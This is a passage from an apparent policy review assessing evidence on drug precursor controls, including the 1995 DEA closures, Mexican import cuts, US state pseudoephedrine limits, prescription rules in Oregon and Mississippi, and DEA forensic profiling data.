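In a Bogotá experiment, by contrast, crime appeared to move to nearby streets, especially property crime. Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019), in *Place-based interventions at scale*, worked with the city to randomly assign 1,919 streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, better municipal services, both or neither. According to the published abstract, the results rule out a total reduction in crime of more than 2 to 3 percent, though they also suggest a 5 percent fall in homicide and rape across the city. This study deserves more weight than a single study among dozens normally would, because its size helps with the problem that Weisburd and Green identified. Blattman and colleagues suggest that crimes with a sustained motive move more easily than crimes of passion. If that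 is right, drug production and weapons procurement should be among the activities most likely to move.

### Why supply chains may behave differently

Street offenders tend to stay near places they know because unfamiliar streets take more effort and carry more risk. This is one reason displacement of street crime is often limited, and why researchers look for it a few blocks away. A chemical broker can switch to a supplier on another continent without travelling, perhaps through someone he already does business with, so the nearest country may be no more attractive to him than a distant one.

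The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing expects career criminals and people who offend for money to look for alternatives more often than opportunists do when a crime is blocked. A shoplifter may give up when a supermarket improves its security, but a trafficking organization that gives up loses its income. A government that wants a weapon has even more reason to keep looking. The street studies are probably a better guide to home producers and isolated attackers, who have fewer contacts and less money, than to traffickers or governments.

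B is also much harder to choose for an international market. The activity could move to any country with a suitable supplier, or to a method that uses a different input, and some of those countries may publish no useful data. If 40 shipments moved evenly to ten countries that already handled 1,000 each, each country's total would rise by only 0.4 percent.

There may also be no comparison country that the rule leaves unaffected. If the rule makes a drug scarce worldwide, harm falls in the comparison country too, and the usual calculation understates the benefit. The calculation overstates the benefit if producers divert sales to that country and harm rises there. The quotient also gives every incident equal weight, so it doesn't capture changes in how much harm each incident does.

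### Deterred attempts and rare attacks

Successful deterrence leaves almost no record. Someone who considers making a weapon but drops the idea after learning that suppliers check their customers never appears in a seizure report or a list of denied licenses. Zero denials can result from a very effective control or from a control on something nobody wanted to do, so they aren't evidence that the control succeeded or that it is unnecessary.

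When attacks are rare, counting them is a poor way to tell whether a control reduced them. Suppose independent attacks occur on average once every ten years, and a control halves the rate. The chance of a decade without an attack rises from 37 percent to 61 percent. Such a decade is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely if the control works as if it does nothing, so it is weak evidence that the control works.

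Even if researchers knew the original rate exactly, they would need 30 years without an attack to reject "no effect" at the usual 5 percent level. A control that halved the rate would produce such a run only 22 percent of the time. To have about a four-in-five chance of detecting a halving, researchers would need roughly 200 years of data, during which the technology, the attackers and the rules would all have changed.

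Differences in the size of attacks make this worse. If nine attacks would each kill 10 people and a tenth would kill 5,000, a control that stopped only the nine smaller ones would cut the number of attacks by 90 percent but deaths by less than 2 percent. Frequent small attacks are therefore a poor guide to catastrophic ones, particularly if different people commit the two kinds.

When attacks are rare, researchers have to rely more on evidence about the steps that come before them. Purchase records, court files and interviews can show whether a supplier's refusal ended a project, delayed it or sent the buyer to someone else. Interviews have helped with street crime. Ratcliffe and Breen cite a Jersey City study in which people involved in prostitution and drug dealing tended to resist moving elsewhere after a police crackdown. But interviewees are rarely a random sample, and court files cover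 only people who were caught. Both may miss the buyers who were best at finding another source and the people who gave up before contacting a supplier.

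## Time-series studies of large cuts in methamphetamine precursors

In May 1995 the Drug Enforcement Administration shut down two companies that appear to have supplied more than half of the precursor for American methamphetamine. The closures affected the whole country at once, so no unaffected states could serve as a comparison. Researchers instead compared the months before and after the closures, a method called interrupted time-series analysis. Most of the evidence on later precursor cuts in Mexico comes from the same method.

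An analyst takes a monthly count, such as hospital admissions, estimates its level and trend before a control took effect, and projects both forward. The estimated effect is the gap between the projection and the actual count. Suppose admissions start at 100 a month and rise by 2 every month, and a control takes effect at the start of month 25. The projection for that month is 148, so if there are 90 admissions, the estimated fall is 58, or 39 percent. Comparing the 90 with the previous 24 months' average of 123 would give a fall of only 27 percent.

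Neighboring months tend to resemble each other, so a run of low months may be ordinary drift. Analysts usually account for this with an autoregressive integrated moving average (ARIMA) model, which estimates how much each month depends on earlier ones and how long a chance shock lasts. They then test whether the level shifted at the chosen date by more than those patterns would produce.

Even a good model can't separate the effects of two events that happen in the same month, so many studies add a control series, usually the same measure for a drug that the rule didn't cover. If heroin admissions fall along with methamphetamine admissions, the cause is probably general, such as a change in how hospitals record drug cases. If only methamphetamine admissions fall, the cause is specific to methamphetamine, but it may still not be the rule.

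### The closures of 1995

In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) traced the aftermath in California. The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90 percent to 20 percent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50 percent, admissions to drug treatment by 35 percent, and felony methamphetamine arrests by 50 percent. Methamphetamine use among people under arrest, a measure that doesn't depend on who seeks treatment, fell by 55 percent. Hospital admissions for heroin, cocaine and marijuana did not change, so a general change in the hospitals is unlikely to explain the drop in amphetamine admissions, and few users seem to have switched to those drugs.

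The price took no more than four months to come back down. Purity, arrests and both kinds of admissions recovered more slowly, but were close to their old levels within a year and a half. Price alone is a poor measure of recovery because dealers can dilute a drug instead of charging more for it.

If hospital admissions recovered at a steady pace, the closures averted about four and a half months' worth of admissions (0.5 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.375 years). The true figure may be higher, since methamphetamine use was rising before May 1995 and would presumably have kept rising. That is a large but temporary benefit from an action against two companies.

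Property and violent crime did not fall substantially. This is surprising if methamphetamine causes much of its users' crime, because far fewer arrestees were using it. Perhaps users who kept buying stole more to pay the higher price, which offset the thefts that others no longer committed. Or perhaps many users would have committed the same crimes without the drug. The data don't show which explanation is correct, but they are a reason not to promise voters that a precursor control will reduce burglary.

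A federal law that took effect in August 1995 makes it harder to say what caused the shortage. The law extended the wholesale rules to products containing only ephedrine and let the DEA refuse or revoke a distributor's registration without proving criminal intent. James Cunningham, who led a long series of studies on precursor rules, attributed the 1995 disruption to this law. His team estimated that purity fell by 68 percentage points nationally, almost the same as the 70-point fall in California that Dobkin and Nicosia attributed to the closures. Giommoni and colleagues list the law and the closures as two separate successes, but the two estimates probably describe the same disruption.

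The closures came first and better explain the initial collapse. The law may have prolonged the collapse by discouraging other distributors from filling the gap, which means a lower k in the shortage formula. But monthly data can hardly separate the effects of two events three months apart.

The fall itself is less in doubt. Cunningham's team estimated that methamphetamine arrests in California fell 51 percent and hospital admissions fell 48 percent. A third team, Ponicki and colleagues (2013), estimated that arrests fell 52 percent and hospital discharges fell 62 percent.

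### Wholesale and retail rules

Giommoni reviewed the twelve studies by Cunningham's team, which cover 26 rules in the United States, Canada and Mexico. All twelve use ARIMA models, and all but two include a control series. Most of the rules concern methamphetamine. The main results for hospital and treatment admissions are:

| Year | Control | Change in admissions | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
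| 1989 | US wholesale records and import notices | California hospitals −35% | Up to 3 years |
| 1995 | US wholesale rules on ephedrine-only products | California hospitals −48% | Recovery began after 6 months |
| 1996 | US limits on products combining ephedrine with other medicines | No effect in California hospitals | |
| 1997 | US wholesale rules on pseudoephedrine products | California hospitals −53% | Recovery began after 1 year |
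| 2001 | Lower US limit on a single purchase | No effect on treatment in Texas | |
| 2005 | Mexican import cuts | Treatment in Mexico −12% | 1 year |
| March 2007 | Closure of a Mexican importer | Treatment in Mexico −56% | Into 2008 |
| September 2007 | Mexican prescription rule | No effect on treatment in Mexico | |
| 2008 | Mexican ban | Treatment in Mexico −15% | At least until 2009 |

Each percentage is relative to admissions just before that rule, so the 1995 and 1997 falls can't be added together. California's market had largely recovered from the 1995 fall by the time the 1997 fall began.

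The three American wholesale laws all coincided with large falls in measures of methamphetamine use, while the four federal rules on retail sales had little or no effect on them. In a separate study of state pharmacy limits, *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) found that the limits closed many laboratories but did not make the drug scarce. Large producers don't rely on boxes of cold tablets bought at pharmacies. The Mexican importer that authorities closed in 2007 was accused of illegally importing more than 60 tons of pseudoephedrine. Gathering that much from American pharmacies under the federal limit of 9 grams a month would take at least six million maximum purchases, or about half a million people each buying the maximum every month for a year.

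Judging by the effects of the next two laws, producers probably recovered from the 1995 shortage by switching from ephedrine to pseudoephedrine, which was still unregulated. The 1996 law covered combination products, which large producers apparently didn't use much, and it had no detectable effect on admissions, arrests or purity. When the 1997 law extended the wholesale rules to pseudoephedrine, admissions again fell by half.

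Regional differences support the view that precursors were the cause. Users in Hawaii preferred a high-purity form of the drug, and the American laws had no visible effect on the market there. The 1997 law didn't change treatment admissions in Texas either, where few people were in treatment for methamphetamine and supplies kept arriving from Mexico. The Southwest recovered faster than other regions, probably because producers there could get precursors from across the border. A nationwide change in hospital practice or in attitudes to the drug probably wouldn't have produced this pattern. The pattern is also evidence of displacement, since the rules had the least effect where people could most easily replace the American supply.

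As Mexican methamphetamine became more common, so did smoking the drug, which was the usual practice in Mexico. In California, treatment admissions of people who smoked methamphetamine rose by 40 percent after the 1996 law. Admissions of people who injected it fell by 26 percent after the 1995 law and were still below their old level nine years later. Giommoni counts the shift from injecting to smoking as a benefit because injecting is the riskiest way to take the drug. If he is right, displacement to Mexican suppliers reduced the harm per dose, at least for a time.

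### Mexico's import cuts and the 2007 closure

Mexico was importing more pseudoephedrine than its cold medicine makers could need, and in November 2005 the government began reducing imports. Treatment admissions for methamphetamine fell by 12 percent in Mexico and 11 percent in Texas, but the number of American users didn't change measurably. The drug became weaker because producers who ran short of pseudoephedrine switched to a method that doesn't need it. In *Mexico's precursor chemical controls*, Cunningham, Maxwell and colleagues found that the share of samples seized in the United States that contained the most potent type fell by about 40 percent. A weaker product might explain why treatment admissions fell while the number of users stayed about the same.

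Closing the importer in March 2007 had a much larger effect. Authorities accused the company of using false import permits and seized more than $200 million in cash. Methamphetamine treatment admissions then fell by 56 percent in Mexico and 48 percent in Texas, while admissions for alcohol, heroin and cocaine barely changed. Cunningham, Liu and Callaghan (2016), in *Essential/precursor chemicals and drug consumption*, estimated that the number of Americans who had used methamphetamine in the past year fell by 35 percent, and the number who had used it in the past month by 45 percent.

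American market data confirm a shortage. The price of a pure gram rose from $150 to $284 during 2007, and average purity fell from 57 to 41 percent, according to a US Justice Department drug intelligence assessment from late 2008. Positive results in workplace drug tests fell by 39 percent over the same year. Police in twenty cities reported that the drug was harder to get. On the Pacific coast, some wholesalers who had easily obtained 20 pounds before mid-2007 could get only 10, and some who had supplied 10 could supply only one or two.

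The closure may not deserve all the credit. The Justice Department's analysts attributed the shortage to Mexico's import restrictions, which became tighter every year from 2005. The American price also seems to have begun rising in the first quarter of 2007, too soon for the closure to have had much effect. The two explanations are compatible, because producers depend more on an illegal importer when legal imports are shrinking, so losing it hurts them more. But the 56 percent probably includes some of the delayed effect of the import cuts, and the closure might have achieved less without them.

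Giommoni also found that the Cunningham studies date the Mexican restrictions inconsistently. Two of them use November 2005, when imports began to fall. A third also tests January 2005, when the government had only decided to strengthen its controls, and finds that the share of potent samples fell by 62 percent from that date. If producers might have reacted to an announcement, the other two studies should have tested January 2005 too. Giommoni sees no proof of manipulation, but a researcher who can choose among several plausible dates is more likely to find one that matches a sudden change. This is one reason he wants future studies to register their methods in advance.

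Supply began to recover within about a year. By the second quarter of 2008, a pure gram of methamphetamine cost $238, 16 percent below the peak but still 59 percent above the January 2007 price. Traffickers diverted ephedrine through South America, and Argentina's ephedrine imports rose from 5 metric tons in 2006 to 26 in 2007. Some Mexican organizations moved production to California, where groups of buyers were pooling pharmacy purchases. Mexico's full ban in 2008 had no measurable effect on American indicators, perhaps because the earlier measures had already removed most of the pseudoephedrine.

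The number of American users stayed down for much longer. It had only partly recovered by 2013 and was still below its earlier level when the data ended in 2014, well beyond the two-year limit that Giommoni and colleagues give for methamphetamine controls. This could be partly because fewer people started using methamphetamine during the shortage. But many other things can change the number of users over seven years, and a control series of heroin and marijuana users wouldn't reveal a change that affected only methamphetamine. The fall in 2007 is therefore much better evidence of the closure's effect than the low numbers in 2012.

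### Cocaine and heroin chemicals

The 1989 American law also covered chemicals for refining cocaine and heroin, which producers used mostly abroad. Cunningham's team found that the price of heroin rose by 93 percent and its purity fell by 40 percent. The price of cocaine rose by 36 percent, but its purity fell by only 4 percent. Later rules on these chemicals had less effect. A 2005 rule on mixtures containing the main heroin chemical had no measurable effect, probably because producers rarely used mixtures. Two rules on cocaine chemicals each affected only one of three measures. Seizures fell by 29 percent after the 1992 rule, and the price rose by 25 percent after the 1995 rule. These two results are weak evidence, because when three measures are tested for every rule, one will sometimes change by chance.

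The exception is the December 2006 rule on sodium permanganate, a substitute for a refining chemical that the 1989 law had restricted. American production and exports of the substitute had surged in the years before the rule. After the rule, the price of cocaine doubled, its purity fell by 35 percent, and past-month use fell by 29 percent. Delcher and colleagues (2017), a separate team, found about 221 fewer cocaine-related hospital stays a month among pregnant women and 128 fewer among newborns. Their result is good evidence that cocaine use fell, but it doesn't show that the rule was the cause.

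Giommoni doubts the timing because Cunningham's team assume that a restriction on refining chemicals affects retail prices and purity immediately, yet cocaine takes 18 to 24 months to get from a Colombian coca field to an American street. They argue that producers hold no stockpiles of the chemicals. That might explain why refining stopped quickly, but not why a dealer in New York would run short while months of finished cocaine were still in transit. The American cocaine market began to change in 2007, so the December 2006 rule could have been the cause if cocaine took around six months to get from refinery to street, but not if it took 18.

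Colombia also changed its drug policy at about the same time. Juan Manuel Santos became defense minister in July 2006 and shifted effort from destroying coca plants to seizing cocaine and closing laboratories. Between 2006 and 2009, cocaine seizures rose by 60 percent and laboratory closures by 26 percent. This policy change fits the timing better because it began five months earlier and seizures remove cocaine already partway to market. It may not have been enough by itself to double the American price, but a study that omits it can't show that a chemical caused the whole change.

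The drug policy scholar Jonathan Caulkins wrote that Cunningham's cocaine study was either the most important drug policy paper of the century or wrong. Giommoni has no evidence that it is wrong. He accepts the findings on American methamphetamine in the 1990s, which other researchers have confirmed, but thinks the results for Mexico, Canada, cocaine and heroin need more research.

### Canada as a check on the method

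Canada's results are the strangest in the series. It introduced licensing for ephedrine and pseudoephedrine in January 2003, checks on buyers that July, and limits on solvents and acids in January 2004. The purity of methamphetamine in the United States rose by 16 percentage points after the first rule and 14 after the second, then fell by 14 after the third. The first two rules restricted the central ingredients and the third less critical ones, so if anything the effects should have been reversed. Hospital admissions in Canada rose by about 20 percent after each of the last two rules.

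Cunningham's colleague Russell Callaghan and his team suggested that the rules drove out small producers and let larger, more skilled organizations take over. This is plausible in principle, but Giommoni objects that other research found growing numbers of sellers, importers and exporters in Canada between 1999 and 2009. That growth would be unexpected if a few large groups were taking over the trade.

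A simpler possibility is that purity sometimes moves by 15 points for reasons unrelated to precursor rules, and that three rules within a year were bound to fall close to some of those movements. If so, the Canadian figures roughly indicate how large a change must be before it can be attributed to a rule with much confidence. The 17-point fall in purity after the 1989 law is about as large as the Canadian swings. The 12 percent fall in Mexican treatment admissions after the import cuts is smaller than the 20 percent rise in Canadian hospital admissions. The collapse in purity in 1995 is more than four times as large as the largest Canadian change, and the fall in Mexican treatment admissions in 2007 is also well outside the Canadian range.

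### What concentration explains

The two disruptions that pass this test most easily are those in which authorities closed companies with a very large share of the diverted supply. This supports the idea that concentration determines how big a shortage can be. But shortages can also occur without the closure of a dominant company. The 1997 law involved no such closure, yet it coincided with a fall in California's hospital admissions as large as the one in 1995. It imposed duties on the wholesale trade that large producers depended on, while the retail rules covered a channel they didn't need. Choosing the right stage of the supply chain may therefore matter as much as the number of suppliers at that stage.

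The concentration of production explains much less about how long a shortage lasts. Only nine factories worldwide made ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, according to Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*, relaying reporting by the *Oregonian* newspaper. Yet traffickers found new supplies within 18 months of the 1995 closures and began to find them within a year of the 2007 closure. Brokers, importers and distributors in many countries handle shipments between the factory and the drug laboratory, and any of them can divert one.

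Enforcement could also explain some of the differences in how long shortages lasted. Giommoni and colleagues note that none of the studies they reviewed examined in depth how strictly governments enforced their rules. A shortage may have ended because traffickers found a new source or because inspectors stopped looking. More inspections would help in the second case, but they would do little against Mexican producers who had learned to make the drug without pseudoephedrine and so no longer needed an importer like the one Mexico closed in 2007.

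## Comparisons between places with and without pseudoephedrine sales limits

Between 2004 and 2006, 35 US states limited retail sales of pseudoephedrine. Because the limits began on different dates, researchers could compare states that had them with states that didn't yet, a comparison the national precursor cuts hadn't allowed. The limits closed many small laboratories, but it is much less clear whether they reduced methamphetamine use.

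### The state limits

Researchers usually make this comparison with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose police find 14 laboratories a month in each of two states. One adopts sales limits and its count falls to 7, while the other has no limits yet and its count falls to 12. Researchers use the second state's drop of two to estimate what would have happened in the first without limits, so the estimated effect of the limits is the other five, or 36 percent of the original 14.

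Dobkin and colleagues extended this to monthly data from all the states with the equation

Y(s,t) = β × L(s,t) + α(s) + γ(t) + ε(s,t).

Y is the outcome in state s and month t, and L is 0 before the state has limits and 1 afterwards. The α term gives each state its own normal level, γ captures anything that changed the outcome in every state that month, and ε is the unexplained remainder. β measures the effect of the limits, assuming that outcomes in adopting states would otherwise have followed the same trend as those in other states. Dobkin and colleagues checked the year before each law and found no sign that laboratory counts in the adopting states were already diverging.

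The comparison group mattered a lot because laboratory counts had started to fall nationally before most of the laws took effect, and by 2007 they were less than half their level before 2004. A before-and-after study would have attributed the whole fall to the limits. Dobkin and colleagues estimated that the limits reduced the count by about 5 laboratories a month in the average state, from a base of 13.9, which is the 36 percent in the example. The number of laboratories that could make less than two ounces at a time fell by 32 percent, and the number that could make two to eight ounces fell by 54 percent. The number of larger laboratories fell by 22 percent, which could be chance. Weighting each laboratory by its capacity, they estimated that domestic production fell by about 25 percent, or by 17 to 28 percent under other assumptions.

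These figures count only the laboratories that police discovered, and the sales logs may have helped police discover a larger share of all laboratories. If so, the total number of laboratories fell by more than the figures show. For example, if half of all laboratories close but the chance of discovering each remaining one rises by a tenth, police find only 45 percent fewer.

Methamphetamine cost an average of $49 a gram before the limits. Estimates of the change in price ranged from a fall of $1.83 to a rise of $2.89, and none was distinguishable from zero. Purity rose slightly if it changed at all, so there was no sign of an increase in the price per pure gram. There was also no detectable change in positive drug tests among workers and hospital patients, or in arrests for possession or sale.

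The study's null results are good evidence against a large fall in methamphetamine use, but they don't prove that Mexican suppliers replaced all of the lost supply. According to a DEA estimate for 2004, laboratories that could make less than ten pounds supplied about 35 percent of the methamphetamine Americans used. A 26 percent cut in those laboratories' output would remove only about 9 percent of the total supply. The workplace tests can rule out a change of 10 percent or more, so a 9 percent fall is near the limit of what they could detect. They also show only whether a person took the drug in the last few days, not how much.

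Several large retail chains planned to apply limits nationwide around August 2005, regardless of local law. This could have weakened the comparison by making states without legal limits more like states with them. But Dobkin and colleagues got similar results when they looked only at the 22 states that had acted before then.

### What closing a laboratory prevents

Having fewer methamphetamine laboratories is a gain even if drug use doesn't fall, because the laboratories themselves cause harm, which GAO has documented. One provider reported spending more than $2 million on each of two patients burned in laboratory accidents. In Kentucky in 2009, a 20-month-old boy died after drinking drain cleaner left over from production in the trailer where he lived. Making a pound of methamphetamine produces five or six pounds of toxic waste, which producers often pour down drains or dump beside roads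 and creeks. Vapors also soak into walls and ceilings, and later occupants can be exposed to them without knowing a laboratory was there.

Removing the waste from an average site costs $2,500 to $10,000, and the police response can cost another $2,000. Decontaminating an average-sized property costs around $50,000, which the owner has to pay because there is no federal money for it.

These harms are still small next to those of the drug itself. *Is Mississippi's prescription-only precursor control law a prescription to decrease the production* (Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker, 2015) cites estimates for 2005 of $29 million for cleanup and environmental damage and $32 million for injuries and deaths in laboratories. Together these are roughly 0.3 percent of methamphetamine's total social cost that year, which was about $23 billion. The two estimates omit foster care, which cost Tennessee alone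 about $14 million a year. But even if the true figure were ten times higher, ending every laboratory accident would remove only about 3 percent of the total.

### Whether crime fell

Rocco d'Este's working paper *Breaking the Crystal Meth Economy* found a much larger benefit. It used data from about 2,200 counties between 2001 and 2010 to compare states that adopted limits in 2005 with states that had adopted none. Burglaries and larcenies fell by 5 to 10 percent in the adopting states relative to the others, and aggravated assaults and murders fell by similar amounts. Murders that arose from brawls fell by 8.2 percent, while gang and drug-trade killings didn't change. We would expect this if fewer people were violent under the influence of the drug but dealers kept fighting as before. Crime also fell more in rural counties and in places that had had more laboratories.

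d'Este believes that methamphetamine use fell by 30 to 35 percent, which Dobkin and colleagues ought to have noticed. He suggests that both studies can be right if the limits mainly affected a small group of dangerous, heavily addicted users. This makes some sense, since many small producers were addicts who made the drug for themselves and their friends. Workplace tests would miss most people like that. Hospital tests should catch more of them, but Dobkin and colleagues' hospital estimates are less precise.

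The evidence for such a large fall in use is weak, though. D'Este cites a 36 percent national fall in positive workplace tests between 2004 and 2006, but Dobkin and colleagues found no connection between these tests and the dates of the state laws. D'Este also cites a survey in which the share of young adults who had ever used methamphetamine fell by 30 percent in one year. People who quit still count as having used it, so a drop that fast must come largely from changes in who was in the sample. Treatment admissions rose by 34 percent, which might mean that users sought help when they could not get enough of the drug, or that more of them were having problems with it.

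The fall in crime that d'Este estimated also looks large given the share of offenders who used the drug. In 2003, an average of 4.7 percent of men arrested for property and violent crimes tested positive for methamphetamine. If a third of them had quit and committed no more crimes, total crime would have fallen by less than 2 percent, assuming they offended about as often as everyone else. They may have offended more often, and the share testing positive was much higher in some places, such as Sacramento, where it was 45 percent. D'Este's result is therefore possible, but it is not enough to establish a lasting fall in crime. Dobkin and Nicosia found no substantial fall after the much bigger shortage that followed the 1995 closures, and the federal limits reached d'Este's comparison states in 2006, which left little time to measure a difference.

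### Prescription rules in Oregon and Mississippi

In 2011 an Oregon district attorney claimed that laboratory incidents had fallen by 96 percent since his state began requiring prescriptions. A newspaper fact-check, *Oregon district attorney says meth lab seizures* (Kullgren), rated the claim true. The count is correct, but it is little evidence of what the rule did. *Impact of State Laws Regulating Pseudoephedrine on Methamphetamine Production and Abuse* (Freeman, Talbert and Troske, 2016) gives DEA's annual figures, which fell from 632 in 2004 to 232 in 2005 and 67 in 2006. Oregon had already moved the medicine behind the counter in 2005, and its prescription rule took effect only in July 2006, within months of the federal limits. Between 2005 and 2011 the count fell by 95 percent in Oregon and by 94 percent in Washington, which had no prescription rule.

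*Changing over-the-counter ephedrine and pseudoephedrine products to prescription only* (Cunningham et al., 2012) found that Oregon's prescription-only rule had no significant effect, because there were hardly any laboratories left to close. The trade publication Pink Sheet reported that a study funded by the drug manufacturers' trade body reached much the same conclusion. GAO's statistical model, however, linked the rule to a fall of more than 90 percent after adjusting for other factors. GAO attributed the disagreement to differences in method and in when each team had collected its data. Whichever model is right, the rule can't have prevented many laboratories, because so few were left.

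Mississippi is a better test because it had 937 incidents in 2010, the year its rule took effect, and the federal limits were already four years old. Scott Cunningham and colleagues (not the James Cunningham of the time-series studies) compared it with a "synthetic" Mississippi, a weighted average of places that together resembled the state before the rule: Tennessee (29 percent), the District of Columbia (27 percent), Missouri (24 percent) and Kentucky (20 percent). Over the next two years police seized 766 small laboratories in Mississippi, 77 percent fewer than the 3,403 estimated for the synthetic version. The team then repeated the analysis as if each of the other places had adopted the rule, and none showed as large a gap. The price of methamphetamine did not detectably change.

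The estimate depends heavily on the comparison, however. James Cunningham's team put the fall at 50 percent and found no comparable fall in nearby states. But GAO found that incidents fell by more than half between 2009 and 2011 in every neighboring state except Tennessee. Mississippi's count fell by 67 percent, from 960 to 321. If it would have fallen by 55 percent anyway, to 432, the rule prevented only 111 incidents in 2011, about a quarter of those expected without it.

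Both comparisons have flaws. Arkansas also tightened its rules in 2011, so it doesn't show what happens without a new control. DEA funding for laboratory cleanup ran out for most of that year, which gave police less reason to report laboratories. Missouri had its own cleanup program, so reporting may have dropped less there than in Mississippi, which would make the 77 percent figure too high. However, Mississippi reported only 2 incidents in 2014, when the national count was 39 percent lower than in 2010. The rule probably closed many laboratories, but 77 percent looks like the high end of the plausible range.

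Mississippi's prescription rule also sent buyers across state lines. Pharmacies in neighboring states that used the shared tracking system recorded more than 172,000 purchases by people with Mississippi identification. Many of these people presumably just had colds, but police believed that a substantial part of the medicine went to methamphetamine laboratories. In Oregon, whenever police could trace the pseudoephedrine found in a laboratory, it had come from another state. Arkansas and Alabama responded to the purchases by Mississippi residents with laws that, in effect, applied Mississippi's prescription rule to them. Mississippi couldn't close this gap alone, and closing it fully requires every other neighboring state to do the same.

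### Queensland and the Czech Republic

The Australian state of Queensland introduced electronic tracking of pharmacies' pseudoephedrine sales in November 2005. An Australian Institute of Criminology study, *Assessing the utility of Project STOP in reducing pseudoephedrine diversion*, reported that 95 percent of the state's pharmacies used the system, and that consistent use reduced diversion from pharmacies to drug laboratories. In *Pharmaceutical sales of pseudoephedrine*, Mazerolle, McGuffog and colleagues (2016) searched 16 years of monthly police records for an effect on methamphetamine offenses. Production incidents fell, but not significantly (P = 0.15). Possession incidents showed no significant change (P = 0.59), while supply and trafficking incidents rose significantly (P = 0.0001).

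Dealers may have brought in more of the drug from elsewhere to replace local production, or police may have caught more dealers by using intelligence from the tracking system. The study has no comparison state, so it can't rule out a general rise in trafficking either. Mazerolle and colleagues conclude that tracking can reduce people's capacity to produce the drug, but a P value of 0.15 doesn't support that conclusion. A moderate effect would have been hard to detect, though, because the whole state had only about 31 production incidents a month.

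Tracking can even make investigation harder. Police in Indiana and Tennessee told GAO that their older systems let people exceed the limit and then identified them, which could justify a search warrant. The new system refused those sales, so there was no offense to investigate.

Petruzelka (2020), in *The relationship between the regulation of licit medications containing pseudoephedrine*, followed the Czech market from 2006 to 2018. Once the rules tightened, organized groups seem to have turned to neighboring countries for ingredients. As pharmacies gradually sold less pseudoephedrine medicine, large laboratories appeared, Vietnamese organized crime groups became more involved, and some production moved abroad. When the neighboring countries tightened their rules too, supply chains shifted again and more ingredients came from outside Europe.

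This case study uses published literature and public data, so it can't show how much of the change the rules caused. Larger organizations might have taken over anyway. But each shift followed a change in the rules and went toward places with weaker rules, which general growth in the trade wouldn't explain as well.

### The cost to lawful buyers

Mississippians bought about 749,000 packages of pseudoephedrine in 2009 and about 191,000 in 2011, the first full year of the prescription rule. Neither figure includes over-the-counter sales at Walmart, which doesn't share them. Some of the 558,000 packages no longer sold would have gone to methamphetamine laboratories. The rest would have gone to people who instead took another medicine, shopped in another state or went without. GAO could not estimate the cost to consumers because nobody had data on what people paid to get a prescription, and a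 phone call to a doctor costs much less than a visit.

The manufacturers' trade body funded an estimate that extra doctor visits under a prescription policy would cost $59 million, but Freeman and colleagues warn that the estimate gives little evidence for its figures. Doctors and pharmacists were less hostile to a prescription rule than the manufacturers were. In Kentucky surveys, 56 percent of pharmacists supported one, while doctors split almost evenly.

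A rough calculation shows how large the burden could be before it outweighed the savings from fewer laboratories. By the synthetic estimate, Mississippi avoided about 1,300 laboratories a year. At $4,500 to $12,000 each for waste removal and police time, the savings come to $8 to $21 for every package people used to buy. If the rule prevented only the 111 incidents suggested by the comparison with neighboring states, the savings are less than $2 per package. Counting burns, foster care and contaminated homes would raise both figures, perhaps by a lot. Still, a rule that sends many people to a doctor's office for a decongestant could easily cost more than it saves.

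Quantity limits burden ordinary users much less. The maximum dose is 240 milligrams a day, or 7.2 grams in 30 days, so a monthly limit of 7.2 grams allows the maximum dose every day and only adds some time at the counter. Annual limits are stricter. Kentucky's limit of 24 grams a year without a prescription lasts 100 days at the maximum dose, enough for several colds but not for a year-round allergy.

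Another option is to sell versions of the medicine that are harder to convert into methamphetamine, as some manufacturers do. When pharmacy chains in West Virginia stopped stocking ordinary single-ingredient pseudoephedrine, laboratory incidents fell by 40 percent. But the state had introduced annual limits at around the same time, so it isn't clear how much the new products contributed.

### When displacement crosses every border

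Displacement between states in the sample can hide an effect on price. Suppose Oklahoma's limits make methamphetamine scarcer there, and dealers send more from Texas until the price of a gram has risen from $100 to $110 in both states. Comparing the two states subtracts one $10 increase from the other and shows no effect. In the equation, γ absorbs any change that all the states share. A null result on price could therefore mean either that there was no shortage or that every state shared a small one.

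Nationally, average purity dropped at the end of 2005, and the share of hospital patients testing positive for amphetamines stopped rising and began to fall. The state limits may together have contributed to these changes, but Mexico also began cutting its pseudoephedrine imports that November, and a comparison among US states can't separate the two effects. A nationwide fall in use wouldn't support d'Este's result, because it can't explain why crime fell more in some states than in others.

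Displacement to Mexico is missing simply because Mexico isn't in the sample. Dobkin and colleagues note that between 2004 and 2006, laboratory seizures there rose by 35 percent and the amount of methamphetamine seized at the southwest border rose by 19 percent. Both figures depend on police effort, so they don't measure how much production moved. Adding Mexico would help only until production moved somewhere else, as the Czech market did when its neighbors tightened their rules.

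## Laboratory and seizure evidence of new drug production methods

Different ways of making a drug leave different impurities in it, so chemists can often tell which method and starting chemicals produced a seized sample. They can use this technique, called forensic profiling, to detect a change of method even when production moves abroad, which they can't do by comparing US states. It is much less useful for estimating how much of the drug people make or use.

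### What profiling measures

DEA's regional laboratories identify each seized drug and measure its weight and purity. They send a small selection of the methamphetamine to a profiling program for closer study. In 2024, the laboratories received 17,404 methamphetamine items and the program profiled 486, according to DEA's *CY 2024 Annual Methamphetamine Report*.

DEA's methamphetamine samples aren't selected randomly. Laboratories send the first few suitable seizures of each month, and border crossings have their own quotas. Samples must be at least 10 percent pure and can't be tablets, which made up about 11 percent of all items in 2024 and averaged less than 5 percent purity. DEA warns that the results may not represent the whole supply. It still calculates, with 95 percent confidence, that 98 to 100 percent of the methamphetamine its laboratories analyzed came from a precursor called P2P.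 That figure covers tablets, even though the sample excludes them, and the calculation assumes random sampling. The range also leaves out the sample's own figure of 97.9 percent.

The results for 2022 come from DEA's *CY 2022 Methamphetamine Profiling Program Report* and those for 2023 from DEA's *CY 2023 Annual Methamphetamine Report*:

| Year | Samples profiled | Average purity of profiled samples | Share made from P2P | Average purity of all crystalline items |
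|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,016 | 96.6% | 99.6% (second half of year) | 95.4% |
| 2023 | 706 | 95.5% | 98.4% | 94.9% |
| 2024 | 486 | 95.2% or 95.3% | 97.9% | 95.2% |

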